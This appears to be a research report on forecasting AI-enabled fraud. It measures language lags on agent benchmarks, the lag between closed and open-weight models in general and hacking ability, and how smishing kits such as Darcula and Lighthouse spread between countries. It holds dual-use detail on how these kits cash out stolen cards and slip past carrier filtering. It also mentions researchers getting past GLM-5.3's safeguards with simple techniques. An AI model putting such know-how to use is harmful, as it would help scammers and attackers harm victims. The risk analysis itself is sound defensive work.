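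Agents, which plan and use software tools to complete a task, still lose more performance outside English than models do on exams, which only require picking an answer. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents in English and ten other languages on tasks in a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar. An agent passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of three attempts. Every agent did worse outside English, by 8.8 to 18.4 points on average. Scores fell most in Chinese, Japanese and Hindi.

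The gap can look small when measured in time. Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026, averaged 73.6 per cent in the ten languages, beating the 68.4 per cent that GPT-5.4, from March, scored in English. The other languages were therefore about a month behind English in reaching 68.4 per cent, though an older, untested model may have reached it in English long before. The average also hides lower scores in the weaker languages.

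The same research shows how the vertical gap between languages can grow when the horizontal gap does not. Caciolai and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen 3.5, a family of open-weight models. The gap between English and the other languages grew from 8.1 points in the smallest model to 12.7 in the largest, and they concluded that making a model larger doesn't close it. But the English score also rose, from about 18 per cent to 32, and the gap in logits barely changed, from 0.70 to 0.68. If the languages improve at the same rate on that scale, the larger model is no further behind in time than the smaller one.

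Some of the difficulty comes from unfamiliar local conventions rather than the language itself. For *Terminal-Bench-LILT*, Kim, Uhlig and colleagues (2026) asked programmers to write 300 coding tasks in their native languages, based on local problems they had met in their work. One task requires Japanese text to fit a 40-column screen on which characters have different widths. Another requires line breaks that follow the rules of Czech typography. Translating only the instructions into English changed pass rates by at most 7 points in the three languages checked. The agents could read the instructions well enough, but often didn't know the local conventions. Scammers also need to follow such conventions, for example when forging a Czech invoice.

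Claude Opus 5 is first, with 73.7 per cent, in the live ranking in LILT's *The Frontier of Multilingual LLM Performance*, which covers a slightly larger set of these tasks. Progress in the ranking can be abrupt. GPT-5.4 scored 31.9 per cent and GPT-5.5, released a month later, scored 63.0, a jump that a logistic curve fitted to OpenAI's earlier models would not have predicted. The ranking can't be used to measure a lag between languages, because each language has its own tasks and there is no English set for comparison. German is one of the two lowest-scoring languages for the top three models in the paper, perhaps only because the German programmers wrote harder tasks.

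In mathematics the gaps look small. *PluraMath* (Hämmerl, Dementieva et al., 2026) tested 27 models in 18 languages that other benchmarks tend to neglect. On average the models scored 2.15 points lower in these than in four well-resourced languages, with gaps ranging from 0.67 points for Greek and Polish to 4.86 for Amharic and Chuvash. But the models could write only 2,000 tokens per problem and often ran out before they finished, so many scored below 10 per cent in every language, which left little room for a gap. With k = 1, the difference between 5 and 7.15 per cent gives a lag of 4.6 months, compared with one month for a difference of the same size around 50 per cent.

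### How a benchmark can give the wrong lag

The best-documented failure concerns MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems that researchers translated from English into ten languages. GPT-5 solved 97.6 per cent of them in English and 80.0 per cent in French, which with k = 1 would put French 28 months behind. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found two causes. The program that read the models' answers handled only English number formats, so it misread the French way of writing 2,000. Some translations were also wrong. One German translation, for example, changed a discount on every second glass into a discount on each additional glass. After they corrected the questions and the program, GPT-5 scored 99.6 per cent in English and 98.4 per cent in French.

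Errors like these lower the score that a perfect model can get. If a tenth of the Hungarian questions are faulty, a perfect model will score about 90 per cent and never reach a threshold of 95 per cent. A forecaster using that threshold will record a censored lag that grows by a month every month. If native speakers have checked the test and know its ceiling c, the formula can use s / c in place of s.

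The corrected MGSM has a different problem. It is saturated, meaning that the best models answer nearly every question correctly. GPT-5's remaining gap between English and French is three questions out of 250, yet the formula converts it into a lag of 17 months. The results in Anthropic's latest table are also close to saturation, with Fable 5.2 reaching at least 99 per cent of its English score in every language except Yoruba. A half-point gap on such a test is almost no evidence of how long a lag is. The formula works best when the scores in both languages are in the middle of the scale, so a forecaster needs a harder test before the old one saturates, and scores on both tests from at least one model.

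Translation errors do even more damage to tests of agents, which fail if a single name or date no longer matches. Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker (2026), in *GAIA-v2-LILT*, had bilingual annotators check and adapt machine-translated agent tasks in five languages. Success rates rose by as much as 32.7 per cent, and the best result came within 3.1 per cent of English, though large gaps remained in many other cases. On its website LILT puts the average improvement at 20.7 points. (LILT is a translation company, so it has an interest in showing that machine translation isn't enough.)

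Caciolai and colleagues found a typical case in their own benchmark. A task about events whose "titles" begin with "Research" became a task about job titles when translated into Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, and Opus 4.7 failed it every time in those languages. They attribute 55 per cent of that model's gap to the model, 35 per cent to translation and 10 per cent to the grading software. Five people who checked a sample of these judgments agreed with 91 per cent of them. With k = 1, Opus 4.7's scores give a lag of about 6.5 months. Counting only the model's share of the gap reduces the lag to just under 4 months.

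Contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test questions in training, can make the measured lag too long or too short. If the English questions leaked first, English seems to reach the mark earlier than it did, which lengthens the lag. If the translated questions leaked later, the other language seems to catch up sooner than it did, which shortens it. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 51 benchmarks by Microsoft Research India, tested nine sets of questions and found signs that models had memorised them in 45.5 per cent of the model-language combinations tested for MGSM, 21.0 per cent for its African version and 1.7 per cent for the newer Global-MMLU. The detection methods work less well in languages with little text, so a clean result for Amharic is weaker evidence than one for English.

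Many languages have hardly any benchmark history. The 51 benchmarks cover 219 languages, but 48 of these (22 per cent, although the paper gives 36 or 37) appear in only one set of questions. The ten best-resourced languages typically have tests in 14 kinds of task, and low-resource languages in one to three. The Oceanic languages, which include te reo Māori and Samoan, don't appear, so the speakers CERT NZ worries about are among the hardest to forecast for.

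Developers add little to this record. Of 23 model releases that Uppadhyay and colleagues examined, 35 per cent came with no multilingual results, and almost none used tests written by native speakers, such as those in AfroBench. Outsiders can fill in missing scores for old open-weight models at any time, but nobody can test a closed model's Hausa, for example, once its developer has withdrawn it.

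Without any test scores, a forecaster can make a rough guess from the amount of text a language has online. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.86 between translation quality in 29 languages and the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that developers use for training. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) gives these shares as 43.37 per cent for English, 0.20 for Hindi and 0.0009 for Yoruba. But a single team can make a forecast based on web text wrong, as Vamvas and colleagues did when they trained a small model that wrote Sutsilvan much better than the large ones.

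### Exams, writing and speech

A model doesn't need to pass exams to be useful for fraud. MMLU-ProX asks the same difficult multiple-choice questions in 29 languages, and Burkert and colleagues point out that a model can answer such questions without any feeling for the language's grammar. Cohere Labs Community, which developed *NILEAGI-SUB*, a Swahili test based on Tanzanian-style school levels, also warns that a model can sound fluent and still fail the vocabulary and reasoning in a secondary-school exam.

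M-GATE comes closer to measuring what a scammer needs. A model translates English sentences into another language and back again, and three other models judge how much of the meaning has survived. Burkert and colleagues, who rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1, tested 53 models released between May 2024 and June 2026. Average scores rose from 0.33 to 0.51 in low-resource languages such as Kinyarwanda and Fijian, and from 0.82 to 0.85 in high-resource ones such as German and Japanese. The best model scored only about 0.74 in the low-resource group. By June 2026, these languages had therefore still not reached the high-resource group's level of two years earlier, so their lag is censored at about 25 months. By contrast, Fable 5.2's exam scores in Yoruba suggest almost no lag.

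The two results aren't strictly comparable, since the models and languages differ, but a difference this large is a good reason not to use exam scores to forecast how well a model writes. M-GATE scores can also be misleading, because a model may write clumsy Kinyarwanda and still recover the intended meaning when it translates the text back into English, or write good Kinyarwanda and translate it badly. The judges see only the English, so nobody checks whether a Rwandan would find the original text natural.

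A second part of M-GATE tests whether models can tell if a sentence is grammatical. Linguists wrote the sentences around features that English lacks, such as vowel harmony in Finnish, and kept the ones that were hardest for models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.36, and most models were near chance. Models tended to accept faulty sentences as correct, so a gang that can't read Finnish can't rely on a model to proofread its own output. It is unclear how much this protects Finns, because the test sentences are much harder than those in a fake parcel notice.

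For many scams, the model needs to write only well enough to avoid making the victim suspicious, not as well as it does in English. The mark to choose in the first step is therefore the lowest score at which a scam works. That might be 0.6 on M-GATE for a text message and 0.9 for a month of romantic chat, but both numbers are invented because nobody has matched M-GATE scores to victims' behaviour. A language passes a low mark earlier, so the lag that matters for phishing can end years before the lag to full equality does.

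None of these benchmarks tests speech. The nearest dated evidence is Omnilingual ASR, a 2025 system that recognises speech in more than 1,600 languages. Caciolai and colleagues mention it as part of the same effort at Meta as their benchmark. Speech recognition lets software transcribe what a victim says on the phone, but the software also has to answer in a believable voice, which a recognition system can't do. A language's inclusion also doesn't show how well the system recognises it.

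The bank would have to start its own series of tests to find out when cloned Hungarian voices become convincing. It could ask a panel of Hungarians to listen to short phone calls, half of them real and half generated by the newest voice software, and record how often the panel is fooled. A British panel would do the same in English. The calls should include replies to unexpected questions, because a voice that sounds perfect in a prepared recording may hesitate too long in conversation. If the bank repeats the test every six months, it can tell to within six months when Hungarian passed the level English had already reached. It should also keep the recordings, so that a later panel can compare old and new voices after the developers have withdrawn the old ones.

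## Measuring how soon restricted capabilities become freely available

The bank's listening panel would show when the best voice software can fool Hungarians. If that software is a closed model, its developer can turn away suspicious customers, but this only helps until someone publishes an open-weight model that clones voices equally well. The release lag is the time between a capability appearing in a restricted or closed model and appearing in a freely downloadable one. It sets an upper limit on how long controlling access can protect people. The protection is often shorter because criminals also reach closed models through products such as KT Smart Translation.

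### Why abilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, trace the spread of abilities to the falling cost of training. An investment of i dollars buys f_h(i) computing operations, and training turns those operations into performance p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Cheaper chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a, so a given level of performance costs less each year and more developers can afford it (the access effect). A given budget, including the largest, also buys more performance each year (the performance effect).

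Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a company that spends heavily on training, a smaller company and an individual. The heavy spender reaches "Capability X" first, followed by the smaller company and then the individual. By then the heavy spender has abilities that neither of the others can afford. Heavy spenders can therefore stay ahead indefinitely, even though each ability they discover eventually spreads.

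The paper also reports that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, while better algorithms halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these trends would halve the cost of training about every 6.5 months. The cost of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy fell at a similar rate, halving every 6.3 months, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. If costs halve every 6.5 months, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would be about 22 months behind.

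Anyone who downloads a published model skips this wait. When Meta released the parameters of Llama 2 in July 2023, people who could never have paid for its training had it the same day. The gap that matters for misuse is between the leading developer and the best developer willing to publish, and it depends on a few companies' decisions as well as on costs. Governments could also intervene. According to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it.

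A lead in performance stops mattering when extra performance is no longer useful. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which has been over 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s. Writing a fake parcel notice probably has a similar ceiling, so criminals gain little from using a closed model to do it. Breaking into a well-defended network has no obvious ceiling, because defenders keep improving too.

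### The lag in general ability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it found that the best open-weight models were on average 3 months, or about 7 points, behind the best models overall. In May 2026 it put the average gap since January at 4 months, or 8 points. The gaps in points aren't comparable, because the scores had changed between those dates. For example, OpenAI's o3 was 4 to 6 points below GPT-5 in the October scores, depending on the settings, but less than 3 points below it in the May scores.

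Individual lags vary a lot around these averages. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on 18 November, which puts Kimi K2.6 5.0 months behind Gemini 3 Pro. But Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the low end, GPT-5 was already better 8.4 months earlier, while at the high end, Kimi K2.6 was ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released in March. The errors in different models' scores are probably related, so the uncertainty about the lag is smaller than this range implies.

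Closed models also improve in steps, so a small difference in score can change the measured lag by months. GLM-5.1, released by the Chinese company Z.ai on 7 April 2026, scored 149.94, just below GPT-5's 150.00, which puts it 8.0 months behind. If it had scored a tenth of a point higher, it would have passed GPT-5 and been compared with Gemini 3 Pro instead, and the lag would have been 4.6 months.

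Open developers have caught up faster than training compute alone would suggest. Epoch roughly estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-5, yet the model came within two points of GPT-5 in less than six months. Algorithms for language models may be improving faster than those for image recognition did, and developers can also train on the outputs of closed models (distillation).

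Mozilla estimated the lag from the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the work takes a skilled person. It used data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, and the task length for closed models was doubling every 5.5 months. A factor of 1.74 is 0.80 doublings, so the lag is 0.80 × 5.5 = 4.4 months. The task length for open models was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

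At least one forecast of this kind has already failed. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin looked at how far open models trailed closed ones and predicted that an open model would reach the frontier on that date. The best open model was 93 days behind that day, according to the newest available measurement, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

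For each major open model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the open model's weights became public. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days in 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. The leading American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

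The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model is released. No better open model appeared in the 29 days after Kimi K3.1 Pro's release, so its lag grew from 64 to 93 days. A lag measured on release day is therefore the lowest point of a cycle.

The release-day lag is also the shortest wait for any ability that a new model brings. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. It also gave the public the lower level of 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached on 9 June. People who needed only that level may have waited 148 days for an open model, or less if another one reached it first. No open model had reached Claude Fable 5.2's score of 368 by 3 December, so the lag for that level is censored.

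### The lag in hacking ability

General scores can be a poor guide to a particular misuse capability. Moonshot, for example, filtered cyberattack material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, so the model's 64-day lag on general scores is weak evidence of its lag in hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured hacking ability separately since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares two open models with older closed ones on two kinds of test.

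The first consists of tasks that each test a specific skill, such as breaking cryptography or figuring out how a program works without seeing its source code. AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks so it could compare the results with those of earlier years. Of these, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

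The second kind of test is a simulated attack on a whole network. In "The Last Ones", a model must complete 32 steps in sequence to take over a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. V4-Pro's lag on this network was therefore longer than seven months, outside AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months.

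AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks. A model that gets stuck may lack hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. The simulated networks also have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so even a complete run doesn't show that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap had narrowed. But AISI warns against assuming that open models will match the next closed ones equally fast. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. The open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had matched only models from before those jumps. The time open developers took to match a series of small improvements is weak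 evidence of how long they will take to match a large one.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 independently. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also puts the model's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and its overall ability level with that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. GLM-5.2 therefore had a shorter lag in hacking than in general ability.

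The first open model to make part of the April jump arrived within weeks. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3 in July and found that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten runs. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent. But it never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The capability had therefore reached open models by July if the threshold is a single completed network attack, but not if it is arbitrary code execution.

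Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came closer. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that it can build complete attacks on its own, an ability Anthropic had first announced in Mythos Preview five months earlier. They also used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai had held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that unrestricted models are dangerous.

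Outside evaluators agree that GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model at hacking, but they put it further behind the leading closed models. The security company Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, a record for an open model but still short of the leading closed ones, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry reported in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, that it was 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch's hacking index. This is compatible with the five-month estimate, because a model can acquire an ability before it scores as well as the model that had it first.

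### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmark. Across 17 benchmarks, open models in 2026 were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Public questions are more likely to end up in training data, and developers can tune their models to them. GLM-5.2's results suggest the same problem. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs, it scored 75.3 per cent, close to GPT-5.5's 81.0. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 41.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0. Measured in logits, the gap on the private test is almost five times as large as on the public one.

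Contamination may not explain all of that, since rewriting a program is a different task from fixing a bug. Private tests can also make open models look worse than they are. To keep the questions secret, some testers run open models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty set-ups can lower the scores. Some "private" questions have also been available to closed developers, which would make the closed models' lead look longer.

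The choice of public test can change the result by months. Raschka's 71-day lag for Llama 3.1 405B starts on 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. But in SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up*, which scores models on the benchmarks of their own era, Llama 3.1 405B only closed the gap with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. On this measure, no open model roughly matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 (94.1 against 95.5) in December 2024, more than seven months after GPT-4o's release.

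Open models tend to lag further behind on long tasks than on narrow ones, as GLM-5.2's results at AISI show. A long attack can fail at any step. If a model succeeds at each of 32 independent steps 98 per cent of the time, it completes the whole attack in about half of its runs. At 93 per cent per step, it does so in only about a tenth. A small difference in skill can therefore produce a large difference in completed attacks, and an open model may need several more months to catch up.

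Lags measured from a closed model's release can understate how long open developers take to catch up because, as Raschka points out, closed developers may have reached the same score earlier with private models. If a company keeps a model private for three months before releasing it, the lag measured from release is three months shorter than the time the open developer needed. The longer time is the better basis for predicting when an open developer will match a capability. A hospital that wants to know how long it has to prepare should instead count from when it, or the companies that protect it, could first use the closed model.

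Finally, scores depend on elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting the best performance out of a model. AISI made no special effort with the open models and thinks its results slightly underestimate them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower in mathematics without a prompt recommended by Z.ai. Criminals can keep looking for such improvements after the weights are public, so an open model's abilities may grow without any new release. CAISI switched off the closed models' outer layer of safeguards when it measured hacking ability, so those scores may overstate what ordinary users can get the models to do.

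### What a free model costs to use

A model that is free to download still costs money to run. On narrow tasks that both models always solved, AISI's average cost at list prices was $15.17 with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. In a separate comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

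Low prices let attackers try repeatedly. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of the testers' ten runs on The Last Ones. Ten runs are too few to determine its success rate precisely, but if the true rate is one in ten, an attacker has a 65 per cent chance of at least one success in ten runs and a 90 per cent chance in 22. On a real network, however, each failed attempt might alert the defenders, and retrying does not help if the model can never complete one of the steps.

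One test measured the price of attacks outside a simulation. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in the Firefox browser, the repaired code becomes public before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. A criminal gang could afford that price, though it might deter a teenager acting out of boredom.

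Large open models don't fit on an ordinary computer. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which need about 320 gigabytes at one byte each, roughly ten times the memory of a high-end gaming graphics card. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips. Criminals can rent such chips, but the rental company may ask for identification, keep records or close the account. These last checks will no longer apply once a model small enough for a home computer is equally capable.

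Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the best models' performance within a year. That year starts when the closed model comes out, so it includes the release lag. If an open model of any size arrives after four months, a small one follows up to eight months later. The estimate covers general ability and is more than a year old, so it is only a rough guide to hacking or voice cloning today.

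### Choosing a lag

The lag to use depends on the harm and on who might cause it. These are the nearest available measurements:

| What the forecaster wants to know | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| When an open model will match the general ability of a public closed one | 2 to 6 months at release | Raschka, December 2026 |
| When an open model will match a closed one at hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry, October 2026 |
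| When an open model will get as far in a long, unsupervised attack | about 7 months or more | AISI, July 2026 |
| When a home computer can run a model with that general ability | up to 12 months | Epoch AI, August 2025 |
| When an open model can hold a phone call in a cloned Hungarian voice | unknown | none |

When a misuse requires only a low level of ability, a forecaster should first check whether an open model already has it. Open models have probably been able to write a convincing fake parcel notice in English for years, so for that scam the release lag is over and none of the figures in the table applies.

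If a closed model gains a new hacking ability in January and the lag is 4 to 7 months, an open model will have it between May and August. A company that needs three months to replace its old servers should start by February. If it plans to finish in August and the open model arrives in May, attackers will have three months to use the ability against those servers. If the January ability is a jump like the one in April 2026, the open model may arrive before May or after August.

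The bank should include the best open-weight voice software in its six-monthly listening tests. If the closed software first fools the panel in January 2027 and the open software first does so in July 2028, the release lag for cloned Hungarian voices is about 18 months, give or take six. The bank can't get its answer by adding a release lag measured on English tests to the language lag for Hungarian, because an open model may match a closed one in English and still be far behind it in Hungarian, or a small Hungarian team may publish a voice model before any large developer does.

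## Dating the spread of crime tools between markets

The market lag is the time between a crime tool's first recorded use in one country and its first recorded use in another. For the bank in Budapest, it is more useful than a language lag or a release lag because it includes the months criminals spend finding phone numbers, recruiting staff and working out how to turn stolen data into money. It is also harder to measure, because researchers can't go back and observe the first fake parcel notice arriving in Hungary the way they can rerun a benchmark on an old open-weight model.

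The best-documented recent cases are phishing kits from Chinese-language sellers, whose customers send fake delivery notices and toll bills by text message.

### What the sellers supply

Criminals were renting phishing services years before ChatGPT. Microsoft investigated one called BulletProofLink, whose operators said it started in 2018. It hosted the fake pages and sent its customers the passwords that victims typed in.

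The newer services involve more specialists. In November 2025 Google sued 25 unnamed people over a kit called Lighthouse. Krebs on Security (2025), a cybercrime news site, summarises the five groups in the complaint. Developers write the software, data brokers supply lists of targets, and spammers send the messages. A "theft group" turns the stolen data into money, and administrators run the Telegram channels where customers get help and recruits find work. Google sued under a racketeering law, so it had a reason to present the defendants as one enterprise. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, describes the wider campaign as highly decentralised.

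Lighthouse cost $88 for a week or $1,588 for a year, according to *Inside the Lighthouse and Lucid PhaaS Campaigns Targeting 316 Global Brands* by Netcraft, a British company that finds phishing sites and gets them taken down. Customers could choose from more than 600 templates, each imitating a page of a real organisation's website. They could search the templates by region and country, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Files Lawsuit to Dismantle 'Lighthouse' Smishing Kit*.

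The software and templates, such as the Lighthouse kit's fake page for the Albanian post office, reach every customer at once. Netcraft has also seen sites built with another kit, Darcula, receive new features without being reinstalled.

Gangs can extend message delivery to new countries almost as easily. Silent Push's *Smishing Triad* points out that every phone number includes a country code, so a gang can target places as small as Iceland or Kosovo. Many of Darcula's customers send messages through Apple's iMessage or through RCS, a newer replacement for text messages on Android phones. Neither service charges per message, and encryption can stop phone companies from filtering the messages.

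Other parts need work in each country. Gangs need lists of working phone numbers and a pretext that people there will believe, such as an unpaid toll in a country with toll roads. They also need staff, because banks' one-time codes expire within minutes and someone has to be watching when a victim enters one. Lighthouse's developer claims to have more than 300 "front desk staff worldwide", who mostly help with the fraud and with cashing out.

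Cashing out used to be the most local step, since it usually required a mule account in the victim's country. These kits have loosened that requirement by helping thieves load stolen cards into digital wallets on phones they control. The thieves then sell the phones or shop with them. Silent Push reproduces a Chinese-language seller's picture of ten phones for sale, each holding four to six wallets from British financial institutions. A phone can cross a border, so the buyer doesn't need an accomplice with a British bank account. The buyer still needs people to spend the money, and Krebs notes that the gangs have operations in countries such as Singapore and Australia, where mules buy goods with the stolen cards. A country is probably harder to reach if its banks require more than a texted code to add a card to a new phone.

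### Darcula, Lucid and Lighthouse

The three best-known kits, Lucid, Darcula and Lighthouse, have different developers but share customers. According to The Hacker News, a group called XinXin is behind Lucid and has also used the other two. Security companies often call the whole network the Smishing Triad ("smishing" is phishing by text message).

Darcula was the first of the three to get wide attention. When Netcraft's *Out of the Shadows* described it in March 2024, its developer claimed about 200 templates for brands in more than 100 countries, and Netcraft had found over 20,000 web domains connected to it. Most of the templates imitated postal services. One of the first people to investigate Darcula started after receiving one of its messages in Hebrew.

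Customers of this version of Darcula could imitate only the brands in its library, which gave small local banks some protection. Netcraft's *The Bleeding Edge of Phishing* reported in February 2025 that the next version would remove that protection. Customers would be able to enter any website's address and get back a copy with a form for stealing card details, so they could imitate a regional bank in Hungary even if no developer in China had thought it important enough to make a template for it.

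On 23 April 2025, Darcula's developers added generative AI to their phishing kit. Netcraft's *AI-Enabled Darcula-Suite Makes Phishing Kits More Accessible, Easier to Deploy* describes a demonstration in which the software wrote an address form in Chinese, added more fields on request and translated the result into English. Netcraft concluded that customers could now produce forms in any language. The demonstration supports this only for Chinese and English, two of the languages that models handle best, although a form with labels such as "Name" and "Postcode" is much easier to translate than a conversation.

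Other sellers were also offering kits with AI page generators and help delivering messages in particular regions, which Google Cloud calls "localization-as-a-service". One of these kits, YY Lai Yu, was first advertised in August 2024.

By September 2025, Netcraft had linked the phishing kits Lucid and Lighthouse to more than 17,500 domains that imitated 316 brands from 74 countries. Lucid's customers had imitated 164 brands from 63 countries, and Lighthouse's customers had imitated 204 brands from 50. If the totals cover only these two kits, 52 brands and 39 countries appear in both counts. The second kit to arrive in a country is therefore often a competing product that does much the same thing, and its arrival shouldn't count as a separate spread.

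It is tempting to put the published country counts in order and draw a curve through them:

| Reported | Kit | Countries | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | probably an early Smishing Triad kit | 13 | countries whose postal services it imitated |
| March 2024 | Darcula | over 100 | home countries of brands with templates, as the developer claims |
| April 2025 | all Smishing Triad kits | 121 | countries named in web addresses |
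| September 2025 | Lucid and Lighthouse | 74 | home countries of brands that Netcraft saw imitated |
| November 2025 | Lighthouse | over 120 | countries where Google says it harmed people |

The numbers measure different things, so the curve would misleadingly show the kits spreading worldwide by April 2025 and then losing well over a third of that reach by September. Even the rise from 13 to over 100 comes from comparing a journalist's list of real attacks with a seller's advertisement.

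### Lawsuits and takedowns

Infosecurity Magazine's *Darcula Phishing as a Service Operation Snares 800,000+ Victims* reports that the Norwegian broadcaster NRK and the security company Mnemonic identified the man they believe developed Magic Cat, the software behind Darcula, as a 24-year-old from Henan province in China. Darcula's activity then stopped, but by August 2025 criminals had moved to a replacement called Magic Mouse (Red Hot Cyber, 2025). Mnemonic linked it to the theft of at least 650,000 cards a month. Magic Cat had collected 884,000 in seven months, or about 126,000 a month. Unless the two counts used different methods, criminals using Magic Mouse were stealing cards about five times as fast.

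A day after suing Lighthouse, Google announced that the service had shut down. Silent Push confirmed that the Telegram channels it had been tracking were gone but still saw many active websites using Lighthouse's code, according to CyberScoop's *Google, researchers see signs that Lighthouse text scammers disrupted after lawsuit*. Ford Merrill, a researcher who has followed these groups for years, told Krebs that the developers would probably disappear for a while and come back under another name. In December, Google also sued Darcula's group, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Sues Chinese ‘Darcula’ Group Over Alleged Phishing Scheme* (2025).

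The action against a newer kit, Outsider, went further. Google sued on 12 June 2026, and the next day the FBI announced that it had seized the group's main servers, about $100,000 and thousands of domains. A federal judge in New York also barred the group's members from using Gemini and other AI tools for their scams, according to Law360's *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing*. The security company Group-IB nevertheless found more than 700 new domains within a month. *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages* (Mascellino, 2026) rightly treats this as proof that the kit survived, but it may be adding domains considerably more slowly. Group-IB had linked over 10,000 domains to the kit before the seizure. If they accumulated during the six months its investigation covers, the kit had been adding about 1,700 a month.

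In October 2026 Microsoft and Japanese authorities acted against three connected services called YAM Store, CoGUI and Iron Man. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft and partners disrupt vast Chinese-language phishing kit ecosystem*, reports that their customers had sent more than a billion messages since January. Microsoft seized domains and disabled over 20,000 accounts, but it is too early to know how much of the trade has moved elsewhere.

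A takedown can delay the kit's arrival in a country it hasn't reached. The delay is likely to be short if the developers keep their code and templates, since their next product can cover the same hundred countries from its first day. Arresting the people who send the messages or spend the money should cause a longer delay, because their work is harder to copy.

### Countries with templates and countries with victims

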